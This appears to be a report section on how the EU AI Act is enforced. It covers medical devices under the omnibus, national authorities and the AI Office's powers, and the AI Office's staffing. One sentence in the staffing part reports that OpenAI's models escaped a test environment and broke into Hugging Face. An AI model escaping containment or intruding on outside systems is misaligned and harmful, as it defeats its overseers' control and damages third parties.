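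This overstates the problem, because Article 43(3) does not create a separate procedure. According to the omnibus, the AI Act also complements product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Team-NB takes a middle position. It says the Act adds substantial requirements to device law, but expects the administrative side to be harder than the technical side. It is particularly concerned about reporting, since both laws require registration and safety reports. It wants the AI Act's reports to go through the existing system for devices or, if that isn't possible, the databases to at least exchange information, so that neither set of authorities misses a problem.

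Opponents of the move fear a gap in protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) calls it a "structural weakening of safeguards for medical AI". Devices would still be labelled high-risk, but their safeguards would depend on future delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of when these would come or what they would cover. Meanwhile, hospitals would be using the systems. The European doctors' committee, CPME (2026), also wants to keep the current rules. It points out that the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine the two sets of requirements, and would prefer more guidance to another change in the law.

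Health Action International's objection about timing seems to me the strongest point on either side, but lawmakers could largely address it by copying the machinery rules, which give the Commission a fixed date and list the parts of the AI Act it must reflect. Without similar terms for devices, manufacturers would get simpler paperwork immediately while patients waited for the safeguards. It would also make sense to see first how much duplication the Commission can remove with its new power to limit requirements.

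Governments are more open to this move than they were to Parliament's. According to the Council of the EU's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, several delegations supported a single framework for medical devices with AI. Some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector.

Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported in *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* says the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, which suggests, but does not confirm, that the part on AI survived. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos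 de productos* (2026), and any change would also need the Council's agreement. Until the law changes, medical devices remain in Section A, and the maker of the cancer software has to prepare for both laws.

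## Who enforces the high-risk rules, and how does that differ from the supervision of general-purpose models?

National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, which start to apply in December 2027. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them. The omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of some AI systems, including high-risk ones.

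### What a national authority can do

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems after they go on sale, and one notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a market surveillance authority can monitor systems remotely and demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. It can also order corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to it, so a complaint from a rejected job applicant, a campaign group or a competitor could start a case.

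An authority can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if the documentation and data have not been enough and it needs the code to assess compliance. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, still considers this power excessive in most cases, because code changes continuously and most authorities would struggle to interpret it. The difficulty of interpreting code seems a better reason to hire engineers than to give up a power that is already a last resort.

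Many of these authorities are existing regulators with a new task. A financial supervisor already examines how banks lend, so it makes sense for it to also examine the AI that banks use to score borrowers. Authorities that check toys or lifts can also check the AI in those products.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues described the drawbacks of this arrangement in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024), before most countries had chosen a model. A new agency can hire AI specialists but may not understand the industries it supervises. An existing regulator knows its industry but may take a narrow view of the Act and argue with other regulators over who is in charge. They thought the best balance for Germany might be a team of AI experts inside an existing regulator.

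EU countries have organised enforcement in very different ways. Cyprus gave the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among some 15 existing bodies, as Euronews (2025) reported. Spain set up a specialised agency in 2023, but other regulators there also take part.

The system will probably be less chaotic than CMS's figure of around 2,000 authorities suggests. It includes bodies, such as the Greek recycling agency, that already enforce EU product law across 38 categories, and many of them will rarely see an AI case. Even so, a company that sells one hiring tool across the EU could face different interpretations of the same rule.

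### Who keeps the authorities consistent?

The European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, is supposed to help the authorities apply the Act consistently. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service, describes the Board's role as advising and coordinating. A standing sub-group brings the market surveillance authorities together. In *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, the AI Office asked each country to send one technical expert and a substitute, and noted that only the authorities and the Commission may attend.

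The Commission has more power than the Board when authorities disagree. If one country restricts a system and another country or the Commission objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides whether the restriction was justified. This procedure can correct an authority that goes too far, but it doesn't help when an authority never opens a case. Marcelin contrasts the Act with EU data protection law, which requires national authorities to cooperate on cross-border cases through set procedures. Marcelin also reports researchers' concerns about uneven enforcement.

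Sioli addressed this subject in a talk to the IIEA, a Dublin think tank, which released it as a podcast, *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act*, on 28 February 2025. According to the IIEA's description, which gives little detail, she discussed how the AI Office could help to ensure "coherent cooperation between regulators across different sectors and Member States". No transcript appears to be public, so it isn't clear what form of cooperation she had in mind or whether she thought the Board's powers were sufficient.

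Sioli argued in the CSIS interview that without a single EU law, Europe would have 27 AI Acts. Her argument concerns the rules, which are now largely uniform. Thibault Schrepel, who mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021, argues in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (2026) that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do. If he is right, companies get less uniformity from the AI Act than Sioli's argument suggests.

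### How many countries are ready?

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. The latest full count comes from a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. As of 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both required authorities, 12 had named one or announced plans, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated none.

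On 29 July, Germany's Federal Network Agency became responsible for market surveillance and complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The German bill also gave the agency the notifying role, so at least ten countries are probably now fully prepared.

Denmark may be less prepared than the tracker suggests. It is among the tracker's nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor, and that people there had no way to complain. This may be because the 2025 law covered only some of the Act's rules.

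The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a country that fails to designate an authority. Postponing the high-risk rules makes the lack of an authority less urgent for systems such as hiring tools, but the bans and transparency duties already apply and need someone to enforce them. All 27 countries have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. Under the omnibus, these bodies can get a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, which would be difficult in a country that hasn't designated one.

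### Sioli on general-purpose models

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, which makes their supervision much simpler. Every provider must meet documentation and transparency requirements. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

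Sioli told Caroli in the CSIS interview that companies can show they comply through a Code of Practice, which turns the legal duties into practical steps. The Commission appointed 17 independent experts to write the code, and Sioli said it is "like a checklist" for the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and more than 25 companies had signed by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

Sioli insisted that the extra questions for companies that don't sign were not unfriendly, since her staff would simply need more information. She also said that trust between signatories and the Commission "goes in both directions".

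Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives companies no presumption of compliance, as Marcelin points out in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. A signatory could therefore complete every item in it, like a checklist, and still have to answer the AI Office's questions. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so companies had no alternative that offered this presumption.

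Sioli said the rules applied first to models that came onto the EU market after 2 August 2025. Companies have until the summer of 2027 to make older models comply. The Act is far more lenient towards older high-risk systems, most of which are exempt until their design changes significantly.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Providers of new general-purpose models had duties for a year before the AI Office gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now also demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

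The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It called each one a "simple request", but Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were more demanding than the name suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

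Mätzler infers that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. This fits Sioli's account, but suggests that the code matters even to companies that reject it, because the AI Office may still judge their alternatives against it. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

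The two regimes differ more in their timing and evidence than in the size of their fines:

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the law regulates | A system for a sensitive use or in a regulated product | A model that companies can build into many systems |
| When checks take place | Before sale and afterwards | Providers need no approval before release, but the AI Office can evaluate the model |
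| Who checks | The provider or a notified body before sale; usually a national authority afterwards | The AI Office |
| Main evidence | Technical documentation, logs and tests, supported by harmonised standards | Model documentation, plus evaluations and risk assessments for the most capable models, supported by the Code of Practice |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

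For high-risk systems, smaller companies face the lower of the two maximum fines. Member states write their own penalty rules within the Act's limits, so the same breach could bring a warning in one country and a fine in another.

### Where the omnibus moved the line

The original Act gave the AI Office a role when one company provided both a model and a system built on it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* makes the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems and extends the rule to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. The extension prevents a developer from changing its supervisor by having a subsidiary build the system.

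National authorities keep four kinds of system even if the same company or group made the model:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, in so far as they fall under Article 74(6)
- systems for the administration of justice

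(Article 74(6) deals with financial institutions, so it is unclear how the third exception works for police and border authorities.)

The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This applies regardless of who made the underlying model, and the four exceptions don't apply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so the AI Office would supervise it on either ground.

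In all these cases, the AI Office supervises the provider. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. The European Data Protection Supervisor still supervises systems that EU institutions supply or use.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. This may require a judge's permission. The AI Office can also accept binding commitments from a company instead of ruling against it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

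Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company see the evidence on file, so that the company can defend itself. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission has drafted more detailed rules on access to the file and on limitation periods, which are five years under the omnibus. On 19 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, but asked for fairer time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. In a case about a hiring tool, for example, an employee or customer may not come forward if the company could identify them from the file.

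### Example: one recruitment tool, two supervisors

Suppose a small software company builds a CV-ranking tool on a language model that it licenses from a large AI developer. The tool is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants. A retailer buys it, and in 2028 a rejected applicant complains that it ranks women lower.

The AI Office supervises the developer's model, but national authorities supervise the software company and the retailer. A national authority can examine the tool's test results and order the software company to correct the tool. It can also check whether the retailer followed the instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight.

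If the bias comes from the language model, the software company may not have the evidence. The Act requires the company to have a written agreement with the model's developer covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. If the authority still can't get essential information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information under Article 75(3).

If the developer sells the same tool itself, the AI Office alone supervises the developer, for both the model and the tool, because recruitment is not among the four exceptions. The national authority still supervises the retailer. If it suspects that the ranking is biased, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request, since it can't order the developer to fix the ranking. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The applicant can also complain to the AI Office directly.

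This arrangement has a practical advantage, because the AI Office will already know the developer's model and a small national authority won't have to investigate one of the world's largest AI companies alone. But the tool's supervisor depends on who made the model, even though both versions can do the same harm to applicants. If the ranking is biased and the retailer also used it carelessly, the second version will need separate investigations in Brussels and in the retailer's country.

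The AI Office's share of high-risk cases may well grow. CMS pointed out before the omnibus that the AI Office would supervise AI agents built by the companies that make the models. If those companies sell more finished tools for hiring or education, the AI Office will take over supervision of more of the market from national authorities.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. Uuk cites a *New York Times* figure of about 40 people for the AI safety unit in September. The AI Office is larger, but Sioli told Caroli in 2025 that three or four of its six units worked on innovation policy and research funding.

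Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). After a series of hacking incidents, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In one of those incidents, in July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More staff might not have helped in that case, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

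Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied to doubts about Europe's approach by promising that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Like Sioli, she also argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. She had presented the enforcement team on 31 July as a step towards AI that people can "understand and trust", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). These statements don't address the complaint about numbers, and Sioli has made no known public statement on it.

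The Commission's call for 40 recruits is a better answer. It covers engineers, lawyers, operational staff and researchers who study AI's effects on society, according to De Biase (2026), in *L'AI Office si rafforza*. De Biase takes this as a sign that the Commission wants to examine real problems and not just paperwork. But even if all 40 joined the existing 36, the total would be less than half of what the think tanks want. The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but sets no number and leaves the money to the EU's budget procedure.

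From December 2027, the AI Office will also need staff for its high-risk systems. AI Founders expects such a small team to act mainly on complaints, which could work badly for recruitment tools. Rejected applicants rarely see how the software ranked the other candidates, so they may never suspect there is anything to complain about.
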